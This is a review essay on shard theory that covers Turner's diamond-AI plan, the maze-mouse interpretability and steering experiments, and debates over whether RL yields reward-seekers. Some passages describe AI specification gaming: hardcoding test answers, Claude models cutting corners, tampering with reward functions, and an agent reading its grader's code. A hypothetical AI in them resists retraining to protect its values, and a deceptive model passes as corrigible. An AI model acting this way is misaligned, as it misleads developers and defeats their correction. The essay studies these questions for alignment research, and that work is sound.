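
### How learned values can be heritable

A reader of the September post had already asked how political attitudes could be heritable when nobody's brain comes with "Democrat" or "Republican" wired in. Turner answered by pointing to mathematical ability, which is heritable although there was little evolutionary pressure to wire it in. He suggested that genes might set how well certain brain regions learn, or adjust how their neurons are randomly connected at the start. AI engineers make a similar choice when they set the spread of a network's random starting weights, which affects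 how well the network learns even though the weights contain no knowledge of the task. Turner expected the heritability of biases to have similar explanations.

The earlier policy-gradient example shows how this could work for values. A single reward of 1 raised the probability of an action from 50% to 73%, while a single reward of 2 raised it to 88%. Suppose that genes alone determine whether a baby's sugar circuit releases the smaller or the larger reward, and that every baby in a nursery has grabbed a juice pouch and taken a sip once. All the variation in how readily the babies now reach for juice is genetic, so its heritability is 1. But every baby learned to reach for juice, and one who had never tasted it would still have a 50% probability of reaching for it.

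Miller himself wrote that behaviour genetics explains variation between people, not how a trait develops. It is therefore hard to conclude from his figures that people do not learn their values from reward.

A commenter called tailcalled pointed out that twin studies nearly always take place within one culture, so they cannot detect what the culture teaches everybody. The commenter also noted that genes can affect which experiences people have. If those experiences shape values, the values will be heritable too. For example, a child who enjoys company slightly more than others may seek it out, and so get more of the reward that strengthens the habit. This could also make heritability rise with age, as people gain more freedom to choose their surroundings.

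One of the September post's authors replied that Miller had misunderstood the assumption about the cortex, which was that its wiring is locally random, so the genome could still influence the larger layout. The author saw no reason why reward circuits could not differ between the sexes or become active at different ages. The author also argued that a genetic influence on which nerve fibres get insulated does not mean that the genome builds a circuit for recognising dogs, or one that sets how boldly to flirt.

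These replies answer Miller's heritability figures, but they make shard theory harder to test. If genes can set the strength and timing of every reward and how each brain region learns, the theory is compatible with almost any heritability.

The small effect of the family is a bigger problem for shard theory. Parents supply many of a child's early rewards, so one might expect children raised together to end up with similar values. Shard theorists can answer that small accidents of experience lead siblings to develop different values, which fits Chan's sixth thesis, that values depend heavily on the order of experience. But this answer makes the seventh thesis less plausible, because it suggests that parents have little lasting control over their children's values. Developers do, however, control an AI's rewards much more completely than parents control a child's.

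Miller was only moderately confident that the evidence contradicted shard theory's assumptions, and he thought a revised version might survive. When tailcalled asked for studies linking particular genetic variants to political, religious or moral values, Miller agreed that there were no very good ones yet. Tailcalled thought that shard theory risked becoming too much of a blank-slate theory. The author who replied to Miller said that if the assumption about the cortex were false, they would wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found, and would trust the rest of the analysis less.

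### New mothers and salt-starved rats

Another reader of the September post asked how shard theory could explain two behaviours that seem to appear without practice. In the first, pregnancy hormones change a mother's brain so that she grooms and looks after her young as soon as they are born. She has never done this before, so no past reward could have strengthened the habit. In the second, the salt-starved rats sought extremely salty water that they had only ever found unpleasant. Someone replied that explanations based on hard-wiring predicted both results better than reinforcement and prediction alone, and that other mechanisms were probably involved.

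Pope later added an innate rule to account for the rats, and a similar rule might make newborns attractive to a mother whose hormones have changed. But that rule would not explain how she knows how to groom them. The proponents could attribute the grooming to an innate routine, since they already accept that newborns have some innate routines. With both additions, shard theory would no longer imply that every value comes from past reward, though most human values still might.

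One reader raised the difficulty of prepared learning, in which the genome makes some fears easier to acquire than others. This is a mild problem for the theory, because people still learn the fears. Another reader cited experiments in which researchers compressed the connections of artificial networks by several orders of magnitude, as a genome would have to. The compressed description could produce networks that performed almost as well before any training as fully trained ones. A short code can therefore specify circuits that work without training, so it is less safe to assume that the genome is too small to do so. The experiments do not show that the genome specifies human values in this way.

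### A review from psychology and neuroscience

Chan had said that he could not judge the ninth thesis and would like to hear from experts. Rishika Bose (2024) took up the question in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* She had just finished an undergraduate degree in cognitive science and wrote the review in four weeks for BlueDot's AI alignment course. Her review is a useful survey, but it is not a specialist's judgment.

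Bose found that shard theory describes conditioning fairly well. Conditioning makes an animal more likely to repeat actions that led to reward and to notice things that accompanied it. She cites a 2016 experiment in which people searched for coloured circles and earned money for finding certain colours. Those colours then caught their attention immediately, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine, a chemical that carries reward signals in the brain.

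But conditioning is only one kind of learning, and Bose thought that the proponents had neglected the brain's top-down control. Someone reaching for a juice box may stop on realising that it belongs to a colleague. She also doubted several of Chan's theses individually:

- Shards mostly care about things in the agent's model of the world. Bose replied that people can become conditioned to reach for juice without ever forming a conscious concept of it.
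- Active shards bid for plans. Chan's example was a juice-shard that learns to bring a memory of juice to mind, but Bose saw no way for the reward system to control what becomes conscious.
- Strategic shards will take control. If a commitment to health were certain to defeat a craving for sweets, she observed, nobody would need to go on a diet.

She thought that people get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from watching and listening to others. A reader of the September post had similarly suggested that people first learn to predict the world, then copy other people, and only then refine their behaviour through reward.

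Some of these disagreements are about words. The September post gives planning a large role, and a proponent would probably describe concern for a colleague's lunch as another shard. The lack of attention to imitation is more serious, because people seem to adopt many values from others before acting on them has brought any reward. A proponent could answer that fitting in is itself rewarding, but would then have to show that this reward explains most of the values people adopt this way.

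The sixth thesis also says that values depend little on an agent's architecture. Bose disagreed, writing that a dog with a human's experiences would still end up with quite different values. A commenter whom Bose calls Martin objected that a dog could not have a human's experiences, since it has a tail, a better nose and different abilities. Martin took the thesis to mean that architecture matters little once two agents have the same abilities and reward signals. On this reading, deafness should affect a person's values in the same way whether the cause is in the ear or the brain. Martin also noted that Chan's example was two kinds of artificial network trained on the same data in the same order, and thought the thesis could mislead people who applied it to animals. Bose considered the remaining disagreement a matter of degree.

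Another commenter, who had spent 23 years in computational neuroscience, agreed with Bose about people but thought shard theory was right about how RL networks learn. The commenter doubted it would be right about human-level AI, which they thought would need explicit goals like those people use when they deliberate.

### Turner's plan for an AI that makes diamonds

In the training plan he published on 6 October 2022, Turner had imagined how an AI might get from simple habits to explicit goals. The plan is a story in which ordinary methods produce an AI that cares about diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values. The AI kills everyone in the story, which Turner accepted because he was only asking whether developers could give an AI an aim they chose.

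1. Developers train a large model to predict text, images and other data. They include extra material about diamonds, so that the model learns the concept.
2. The model learns to act by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Developers then use it to control a robot.
3. The robot receives reward for approaching a diamond and a penalty for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs or some other shiny white object. Because the presence of a diamond is what distinguishes the rewarded scenes, training should tie the habit of approaching to the concept of a diamond. Developers do this early, before the robot understands its training well enough to fake the right behaviour.
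4. The tasks become harder, from walking to a diamond, to winning simulated chess games, to solving difficult real-world mazes, and each one ends near a diamond with a reward. Developers also reward the AI for choosing a 50% chance of five diamonds, or 2.5 on average, over a certain two. The AI learns to plan, and its diamond-shard becomes active in most situations.
5. The AI begins to understand its own shards and how further training would change them. It foresees that if it stopped caring about diamonds, there would be fewer of them, so it protects that concern.
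6. The shards resolve their conflicts by agreeing on one stable utility function, in which diamonds count for a great deal.

Turner admitted that he had made up many of the details. He expected the AI to have other shards, for power, games, human approval and reward. He was unsure whether its concern for diamonds would survive a change in how it understood itself, such as discovering that it was a program spread across a server farm rather than a robot. He thought the early steps would be easier to check, because developers could look inside networks that were still too weak to be dangerous.

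### Soares's objections

A week later, Soares answered the plan in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He began by doubting that this training would produce a generally intelligent AI. He argued that a robot rewarded for approaching diamonds does not need to learn to think, and that if developers add tasks that require thought, the rewards for those tasks will also strengthen other aims, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He was therefore disputing the premise that an agent can become intelligent while diamonds remain its main concern.

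Turner replied that his tasks already required thought, and that developers could put a diamond at the end of any difficult task with a clear finish. He agreed that the AI would also acquire other shards. He added that RL might make the AI more capable than the people it had imitated, by improving how it combined the skills it had copied. Human experts are often good at noticing which facts matter but bad at weighing them, and simple formulas can outperform these experts.

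Soares also expected the AI to acquire aims close to the intended one but wrong, such as a liking for glitter, for stones cut in a particular style, or for being near diamonds. He was disputing the premise that contrasting scenes can single out the concept of a diamond, which matters for Chan's eighth thesis. Turner asked why these aims would replace a concern for diamonds when they could exist beside it. He accepted that the diamond-shard might not form properly, and called this a main way the plan could fail, but he thought fairly simple measures might prevent it. His description of the finished AI included shards for being near diamonds and for seeing them. Both men therefore expected some such by-products, but they disagreed about how much harm these would do.

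Soares thought they would ruin the plan once the AI began to reflect on itself. Many human values operate only in narrow situations. People who could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people or less about those nearby. The stronger feeling also does not always win. A person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it may eventually act on the unease. Soares saw no argument that an AI would resolve its conflicts in favour of diamonds. He was disputing the premise that the shard in charge before reflection will still be in charge afterwards. The plan's last two steps need this premise, which depends on Chan's fifth thesis, that strategic shards take control.

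Turner answered that an AI choosing mainly by the number of diamonds would reject any utility function that led to no diamonds. He thought the enjoyment of mockery might lose out to other powerful concerns, such as empathy, because it conflicts directly with them. Shards for staples and for diamonds would compete only for materials and energy, which they could divide between them. He still considered the worry legitimate.

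This reply assumes that the diamond-shard has a strong influence while the AI is reflecting. One commenter thought that shards for science or for seeking power might have more influence, because they would be closely tied to the AI's planning machinery. The AI might regard its urge to approach diamonds as something to plan around, as a person might regard a craving for ice cream. Another commenter suggested that developers could train reflection too, by rewarding the AI when it reflected and concluded in favour of diamonds.

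*Thomas Larsen's Shortform* summarises the proponents' argument as the claim that shards have an incentive to prevent their own removal. A note on the same page offers the counterexample that many philosophically inclined teenagers go through a phase of nihilism. Such phases usually end quickly, however, so the example is better evidence that reflection can unsettle people's values than that it can destroy them.

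Readers also argued about whether people are a reassuring example. One observed that evolution gave people a collection of partial drives, such as a desire for sex and a concern for their children's safety, and that they still have children. Another answered that birth rates fall as education and income rise, and that a rate below replacement tends towards no descendants at all. If women had 1.5 children on average and replacement required 2.1, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and between 3% and 4% of the original number would remain after ten generations. The first reader replied that nearly everyone in rich countries still doesn't give up having children for the sake of education, whereas researchers at Soares's institute considered it almost certain that an AI trained to care about people would not care about them at all. Falling birth rates support Soares's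 point that partial drives can lead away from the original aim in new conditions, but they don't make it close to certain that the aim will disappear.

Soares also objected that Turner had solved the wrong problem. Researchers at the institute had posed the diamond problem as a challenge to build an AI that definitely optimises one simple thing, even in an idealised model with unlimited computing power. They wanted to learn how to aim a mind at a target, and would learn little about that from an AI that made some diamonds while pursuing other things. Turner answered that he had not claimed to solve their problem, and that they should not have chosen it, because he thought a pure maximiser was extremely hard and unnatural to build. He compared his proposal to recommending deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even from someone who cannot say how the finished network will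 work. Even if Soares was right about the original problem, that would not make any of shard theory's claims false.

### Kwa's list of what could fail

Soares had told Udell that a summary of shard theory might interest him if it said what had to be true about the world for the approach to have a hope of working. Thomas Kwa (2022) tried to provide this in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*. He wrote down a plan, spent an hour with Udell thinking of ways it could go wrong, and published 19 requirements for its success.

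Kwa's plan aimed at corrigibility, a willingness to let people modify the system. Developers would study current RL models to learn how rewards produce behaviour, instil corrigibility shards in more powerful models, and then scale those models to superintelligence while their values formed. The table groups the plan's main requirements by the premise they test.

| Premise | What must be true | What could happen otherwise |
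|---|---|---|
| Developers can learn which rewards produce which shards | The relation is not hopelessly complicated and holds across different training set-ups | Developers cannot choose rewards that give the behaviour they want |
| The same methods work on stronger models | Powerful networks are not strongly disposed against corrigibility, and there is enough training time to instil it | The method succeeds only on models that are too weak to matter |
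| Developers can see what they have produced | Tools for looking inside networks can distinguish corrigibility from pretence | A deceptive model passes as a corrigible one |
| Values form in a predictable way | Bargaining between shards settles the AI's values before some alien form of philosophical reflection does | Good shards in a weaker model lead to unpredictable values in a stronger one |
| Good shards keep their influence | A few other shards do not eliminate the rest as the model grows | The AI stops being corrigible |
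| The result is useful | Corrigibility shards do not reject nearly every effective plan | The AI is safe but accomplishes little |

Kwa argued that shard theory had not removed the problem of inner alignment. Two agents can behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards, so developers cannot choose between them by behaviour alone. Similarly, the contrasting scenes in Turner's plan can rule out a liking for sapphires or chairs, but not for something nobody thought to include. Kwa and Turner therefore hoped for better tools for looking inside networks.

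Chan later gave a small example of how hard it may be to predict what training produces. He compared four networks that had learned a form of addition in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. Three of them used four main frequencies to represent the numbers and the other used three, and the frequencies themselves also differed. A different architecture of similar size used up to 50. This counts against the idea that architecture matters little and makes reliable control over values look harder, though learning to add is very different from acquiring values. Chan thought that only experiments with more relevant tasks could settle the question.

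Kwa thought the main hope of shard theory was its analogy with people, who acquire roughly human values from a reward system that does not specify them. He found this somewhat encouraging about the early stages of training, but not about the point at which an agent turns its tendencies into settled values. His own concern for animals, he said, came partly from his culture, where such concern is high-status, and partly from abstract reasoning about the similarity between animal and human suffering. He had also gone vegan for a month and decided that he had better moral intuitions when he did not associate animals with food. He did not think that a shard opposed to animal suffering had simply outcompeted one that tolerated it. If people's values form in such complicated ways, developers may not be able to use an account of bargaining between shards to predict what a superintelligent AI would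 end up wanting.

A proponent, apparently Turner, objected to Kwa's suggestion that the new problems might be no easier than inner and outer alignment. The proponent thought that inner and outer alignment went against the way minds naturally learn, while shard theory worked with it. He also warned against discussing corrigibility in terms inherited from old debates, and asked how an AI would come to have such a value in the first place. Kwa agreed that he had not been concrete enough about this. He narrowed his claim about difficulty, writing that it was unclear whether his version of the shard theory problems was substantially easier than inner and outer alignment, assuming that the older division was valid.

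## What tests on trained networks show

Chan ended his summary of the nine theses by asking for experiments. He suggested looking for shards in small game-playing agents that other researchers had already trained, and in early 2023 Turner and his MATS trainees were studying one of these. They wanted to know whether a trained network contains several separate aims that are active in different situations. Shard theory's other main claim about trained agents is that they do not generally come to seek reward. Most of the evidence on that claim is more recent and comes from language models.

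### A mouse that ignores the cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent as part of their work on goal misgeneralization. It appears as a mouse in a maze and always starts in the bottom-left corner. During training, a piece of cheese lay somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. The only reward was 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. The researchers trained the network for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. By the end, the mouse got the cheese in nearly every training episode.

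The network has 3.5 million parameters. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and gives a probability to each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has no memory, so the same image always produces the same probabilities.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) moved the cheese away from the top-right corner of the maze, where it had been during training. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes walked past it and headed for the corner. It navigated competently in both cases, though in some mazes it reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

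If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the mouse's route doesn't show which one it is heading for. The researchers therefore ran the mouse through 10,000 mazes and kept only those with a "decision square", a junction where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. They also discarded mazes where the cheese was still in its old region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

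They then tried to predict which mazes these would be, using a logistic regression on three distances:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃))

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, d₂ is the number of steps from the junction to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese. The fitting procedure chooses the weights b₀ to b₃. On mazes not used in the fitting, the formula predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be correct 71.4% of the time, so the formula made nearly two-fifths fewer errors. The mouse's choice therefore depended partly on its situation.

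The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. The mouse took a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but did not take a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner in another.

The effect of d₃ is more surprising. An agent that valued cheese, and valued it less the longer it had to wait, would care only about the number of steps. If each step cut the value of cheese worth 10 by a tenth, cheese four steps away would be worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, whether it was just behind a wall or at the end of a straight corridor. But the mouse seemed more likely to go for cheese that looked close.

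The evidence for this effect was at first weaker than for the others. The two distances from the junction to the cheese are strongly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. When Grietzer and Turner reanalysed the data in April 2023, leaving out either distance reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out d₃ did not reduce accuracy at all. The paper, published that October, reported mostly consistent findings across more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes, which makes the effect more credible.

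### Editing the network

The researchers also looked inside the network. Each layer turns its input into a new set of numbers, called activations. A layer about halfway through produces 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids, or channels, of 16 by 16. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found eleven whose high values moved when the cheese moved. In channel 55, for example, a patch of positive numbers appears wherever the cheese is.

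A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does. To test for an effect, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in the eleven channels with ones recorded in a different maze. The swap changed the mouse's most probable action at the junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the second maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the 11% should have been close to zero, so the channels probably carry other information too.

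The researchers could also redirect the mouse by hand. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and the mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route from the start to the top-right corner. To measure it, they took the probability of each correct step on the direct path to the target and calculated the geometric mean:

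score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These scores are not success rates. If the mouse had a 0.647 probability of taking each correct step on a ten-step path, it would complete the path without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time at 0.695 per step, though in both cases it might still arrive after some wrong moves. Moving the actual cheese gave higher scores than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

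The team also used a second method that didn't require choosing a channel. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese to get a "cheese vector". In a network with only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it would give a cheese vector of (1, 1). The researchers calculated the vector once, with the mouse at the start, and subtracted it from the network's activations at every later step. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the junction, but adding the vector had no effect.

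The researchers made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, by comparing the original maze with one whose top-right end was higher up. Adding it drew the mouse towards the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Somewhat to their surprise, both edits still worked when they added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time.

The team had published many of these results in March, in a forum post with the same title as the paper. A reader of Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only hold the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Grietzer had similarly suspected that the cheese vector might make the mouse blind to cheese in one place. This would explain why a vector from one maze usually worked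 in another only if the cheese was in roughly the same position, and why adding the vector did nothing, since the mouse could already see the cheese. In some mazes the edited mouse behaved exactly as if there were no cheese, but in others it did not.

Someone who appears to be Turner replied to the reader that any motivation must eventually break down into parts that are not themselves motivations. On this view, the cheese-seeking motivation is whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target whose position normally matches the cheese's, and it includes channel 55. This is a reasonable use of "motivation", but it makes the redirected mouse weaker evidence for separate aims, because changing channel 55 could change where the mouse looks for cheese without changing its aim.

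The mouse's movements without cheese are better evidence. If its only aim were to reach cheese, it should have no particular destination once it can no longer see any, but it went competently towards the corner.

### The forecasts

Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked readers for predictions before he published any results. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), he described how Langosco's group had trained the network and asked how it would behave and what his team would find inside it. He said each team member had recorded predictions during the project, and he promised to publish their answers in a later post.

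One question offered three descriptions of the network's aims and asked for probabilities that added up to 100%. Four readers gave figures.

| Reader | A single objective it plans for | Several goals, active in different contexts | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5% | "Depends on your definition" | 99% |
| Second | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Third | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Fourth | 80% | 15% | 5% |

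The team concluded that the first description was wrong. If so, each forecast for it can be scored by squaring the probability the reader gave. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The four readers scored roughly 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.64, so three did well.

It is harder to say which of the other descriptions was right. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had several context-dependent goals, which supports the second reader's description. But the March post also said that the mouse's goals were richer than getting cheese and going to the top right, so the readers who expected something weirder may have been partly right. The fourth reader gave 80% to a single objective, but also gave 85% to the team concluding that one part of the policy pursued cheese and another the corner. This reader may have understood "single objective" differently from Turner, who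 had asked only whether the description held "in some reasonable sense".

Five readers put the chance that the team would reach that conclusion about two sub-policies between 60% and 85%. Another reader refused to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want". The refusal was fair, because readers had to predict what the team would decide, and the team's own theory was at stake.

The forecast most useful to shard theory concerned the effect of straight-line distance. The March post said that the team had used shard theory to make it, and that this was the one behavioural experiment Turner had proposed before the project began. But a reader made the same prediction from the design of the network, which is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small pattern-detectors all over the image. The reader thought that such a network would most easily learn to go right in general and to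 approach cheese when it was near, so straight-line distance would matter. The reader had talked to the team and warned that the forecast might not be entirely independent, but the reasoning does not need shards. If it is correct, the design of the network helped to determine what the mouse pursued, which counts against Chan's sixth thesis, that values depend little on architecture.

### Several aims or one mistaken aim

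Goal misgeneralization allows a network to learn any aim that earned reward in training. In the simplest version of the idea, the network learns one wrong aim in place of the right one. The maze results count against that version, since the same network sometimes pursued the cheese and sometimes the corner, and features of the maze helped to predict which. They also match Turner's earlier informal prediction to Anthis that training on a maze with a red exit would produce one part that favoured a direction and another that favoured the exit's colour.

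These experiments do not show that the parts are shards. Lang's test would require each part to contribute almost nothing in most situations and to keep working when another is disabled. Weakening the pursuit of cheese left the pursuit of the corner working, which meets the second requirement. It is less clear that the parts meet the first, because the eleven channels register the cheese even when the mouse is going to ignore it. Any switching on and off must therefore happen later in the network. In March the team wrote that it did not yet understand how the rest of the network used these channels.

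The name may also have affected what the team noticed. They had expected to find a goal for cheese and a goal for the corner, and they admitted treating behaviour that fitted neither goal as an exception, a mistake they had only recently recognised. The main text of the October paper describes the results as "multiple context-dependent goals" and does not use the word "shard".

Grietzer and Turner thought the effect of straight-line distance ruled out a simple utility function that gave fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounted both for delay. They suggested it was more natural to describe the mouse as a coalition of simple rules whose voting power depends on the context. But they described another utility function that might fit their two strongest findings. It would reward the mouse on every turn for being near the corner, add a constant value for standing on the cheese,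 and assume the mouse did not know that eating the cheese ended the game. They doubted that this function would predict the mouse's choices well, but thought it deserved a fair test.

One commenter objected that the mouse was too weak to be good evidence about more capable agents. The commenter expected that a better learning algorithm, such as DreamerV3, which learns a model of its world, would produce an agent that nearly always went for the cheese, and would have bet at even odds that this agent would find the moved cheese more than 90% of the time. Another participant, apparently Turner, replied that this would be somewhat surprising and that the network was strong enough for its task. Even a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer learned to get the cheese every time in training. An agent trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 by 15 squares still sometimes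 ignored it.

They disagreed less about training. The commenter predicted that if the cheese had been scattered throughout the maze during training, the mouse would have learned to pursue it everywhere, and the reply said there was a good chance that this was roughly right. So the mouse's divided aims may be largely due to training in which cheese and corner always went together. That is compatible with shard theory, in which aims depend on what reward has strengthened, but it means that one cannot infer from this mouse that agents with more varied training will have equally divided aims.

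*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) studied the same kind of agent and noted that shards still lacked a mechanistic definition. It set out to test a narrower claim, that cheese affects the mouse's decisions only within a certain area around the cheese, by comparing empty mazes with mazes where the experimenters had placed cheese.

### From mazes to language models

The cheese vector had more influence outside shard theory than within it. In January 2023, after seeing it work in only a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that a similar method could quickly change a language model's values without further training. He lowered this to 35% in early March, when some other vectors failed on the mouse, and raised it to 65% five days later. In a follow-up on the top-right vector, Turner speculated that researchers might run a model on prompts that invite nice and nasty replies, take the difference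 in activations, and add that "niceness vector" whenever the model runs.

His group had steered the language model GPT-2-XL in this way by May. The method is one of a family of techniques now called activation steering or activation engineering. Turner saw its promise early, and later claimed credit for doing so before anyone had tried steering vectors on large language models. However, Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already extracted steering vectors from pretrained language models in 2022, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge.

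Researchers can use the method without believing in shards. When the method works, it does so because adding a fixed set of numbers shifts a network's behaviour in a consistent direction, which could happen whether the network has one aim or many. Its success is therefore not much evidence for shard theory, though it is a credit to the people who worked on the theory.

### Whether training selects for reward-seekers

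The mouse's behavior also has some bearing on Turner's claim about reward. Only cheese had ever brought the mouse reward, so if it had wanted reward and known this, it would not have walked past the cheese to an empty corner. But Turner's argument was about more capable agents. This network sees only pictures of mazes, so it probably has no concept of reward to care about. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer by its choice between reward without the task and the task without reward, and nobody could offer this mouse that choice.

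Chan thought there was good reason to expect such agents to pursue reward, because training selects for whatever earns the most of it. If the cheese is always in the corner, an agent can earn as much by going to the corner as by going to the cheese, but once the cheese moves around, it has to go to the cheese. If the agent must then also write programs and answer questions, "get cheese" no longer earns reward in most tasks. As the tasks become more varied, fewer aims fit all of them, and an agent that pursues some representation of reward itself has the advantage. Using a comparison from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, Chan likened Turner's picture to general relativity and the older one, in which agents simply maximise reward, to Newtonian mechanics. He meant that the older picture is inaccurate in important cases but a decent first approximation.

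The first of Turner's two answers was that past rewards are consistent with too many aims. Training an agent on human approval selects for seeking approval, but it selects just as strongly for seeking approval until next year and then behaving quite differently, because both aims would have earned the same rewards so far. Turner thought it reasonable to reply that the second aim is more complicated and so less likely to form, but that is an argument about how networks learn, and the appeal to selection was supposed to make such arguments unnecessary.

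His other answer was that training might never produce reward-seeking, even if reward-seeking would earn an agent the most reward, because training can only strengthen things the agent already does or thinks. He illustrated this with a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows no biology. The gunsmith concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles, because a wolf with a rifle would have an enormous advantage over other wolves. The advantage would be real, but no series of mutations would produce such a wolf.

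A later comment, apparently by Turner, gives an example involving AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. In the example, a glitch in the game would give a reward of a million to a player who performed 300 precise actions in a row. Even if AlphaStar had a 90% chance of getting each action right, it would complete the sequence only about once in 50 trillion attempts. The glitch would have no effect on its training until it did.

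A commenter in the thread, apparently Byrnes, pointed out that developers don't want agents to exploit rewards and will choose training methods that avoid it. The commenter had never taken cocaine, knowing that it would be addictive, and also thought a self-aware AI might similarly avoid experiences that would make it crave reward. Chan replied that developers have to judge their agents somehow, and that if they stop training when some second measure looks good, they are selecting for a mixture of the reward and that measure.

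Turner objected that this second kind of selection is very weak. Choosing the best of 12 training runs gives at most log₂ 12 (about 3.6) bits of information about which agent to keep, whereas reward adjusts the network's parameters throughout training. His objection is a good one for a single choice among a few runs, but developers who repeat the choice over many generations of models apply more selection.

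In the same thread, a commenter, again apparently Turner, estimated a roughly 2 to 5% chance that agents would end up driven mainly by something very close to reward, such as the number stored in the reward register. The commenter put the chance that agents would care about reward to some degree for its own sake at about 60%, and admitted to being quite confused about how this works even in people. Chan thought it quite likely, but nowhere near inevitable, that agents would come to exploit their rewards by default.

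These estimates are closer than the argument suggests. An agent could care about reward a little, exploit a badly designed reward often, and still not have reward as its main aim. The wolves show that an advantage in training is not enough to produce reward-seeking, but not that training can't produce it. Whether it can depends on what an agent can already think about when RL begins.

Whether reward is the optimization target also depends on the algorithm, and Turner's essay now covers only policy-gradient methods without planning. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued against him that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. In the earlier example, a reward of 100 had no effect on a policy-gradient agent that never pressed the button for it. An agent that plans by predicting the reward of each option and taking the highest will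 press the button as soon as its model predicts the 100, even if it has never pressed it before. Gwern's objection is strong for agents that plan this way. A comment that also seems to be Gwern's went further, claiming that both people and language models optimise reward and citing the tendency of Anthropic's Claude models to exploit their rewards.

Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for two processes. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the process that adjusts an agent from the process by which the agent chooses its actions. Both processes run at once in a person, but only the second runs in an agent whose training has ended. Turner's claim was about how the trained agent chooses its actions.

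### Exploiting a grader and valuing reward

By 2025, developers of language models were regularly reporting "reward hacking", and people asked Turner whether this had proved him wrong. He replied that the term had covered two kinds of behaviour since Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016: specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, and reward optimisation, in which it tries to raise the score for its own sake.

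Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that gives the day of the week for any date, and tests the program on three dates. The model writes a program that stores the answers for those three dates and returns nothing useful for any other. It passes every test and gets full reward. This is specification gaming. Turner said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut corners like this pretty often and was the worst model he had used in this respect. The stored answers show that the model exploited the grader, but not why it did so. It may have learned that making tests pass is what programmers want, or just acquired a habit that training had strengthened.

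Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes mention reward there. Turner thought this was ambiguous too. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating the many texts in which AI systems talk about reward. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or value it for its own sake. Only the last possibility would contradict his essay.

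Turner found some support in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. By his account, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. An agent that cared mainly about reward should have done it far more often. But the study tested only tampering, and a model could value reward while pursuing it entirely through its answers. Turner accepted that nobody had good experimental data on that possibility. The result also comes from a model much less capable than those of 2026, so it is weak evidence of what newer ones would do.

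Turner himself now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, and gives three reasons:

- Language models have read that clever AI systems are always after reward. A model that comes to see itself as a clever AI system may act accordingly.
- It turned out to be easier than he expected to get a model to adopt a given priority, and reward could be that priority. A developer could simply tell it to.
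- Models already understand the concept of reward when RL begins, so RL can strengthen thoughts about it.

The third reason undermines one of his original arguments. In his story, the robot learned to care about rubbish before it was clever enough to understand the reward button. A language model reads about both in the same body of text, well before it is rewarded for anything, so it already has some of the concepts it would need to seek reward.

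Turner still predicts that ordinary RL will not turn a model into a reward optimizer unless someone deliberately trains or instructs it to be one. To prove him wrong, a model would have to meet two conditions. Given a clear choice, it would have to prefer getting more reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting more reward, over 70% of the time and in a variety of settings. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. This prediction is much more definite than most of shard theory's early ones, but the second condition makes it rather narrow, because a model that valued reward above everything but never tampered with it would not count as a counterexample.

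An agent that took an interest in how it was scored would be harder to judge. For example, an agent taking a test of its hacking skills might break into the examiners' server, leave the answer key alone and read the program that marks its work.

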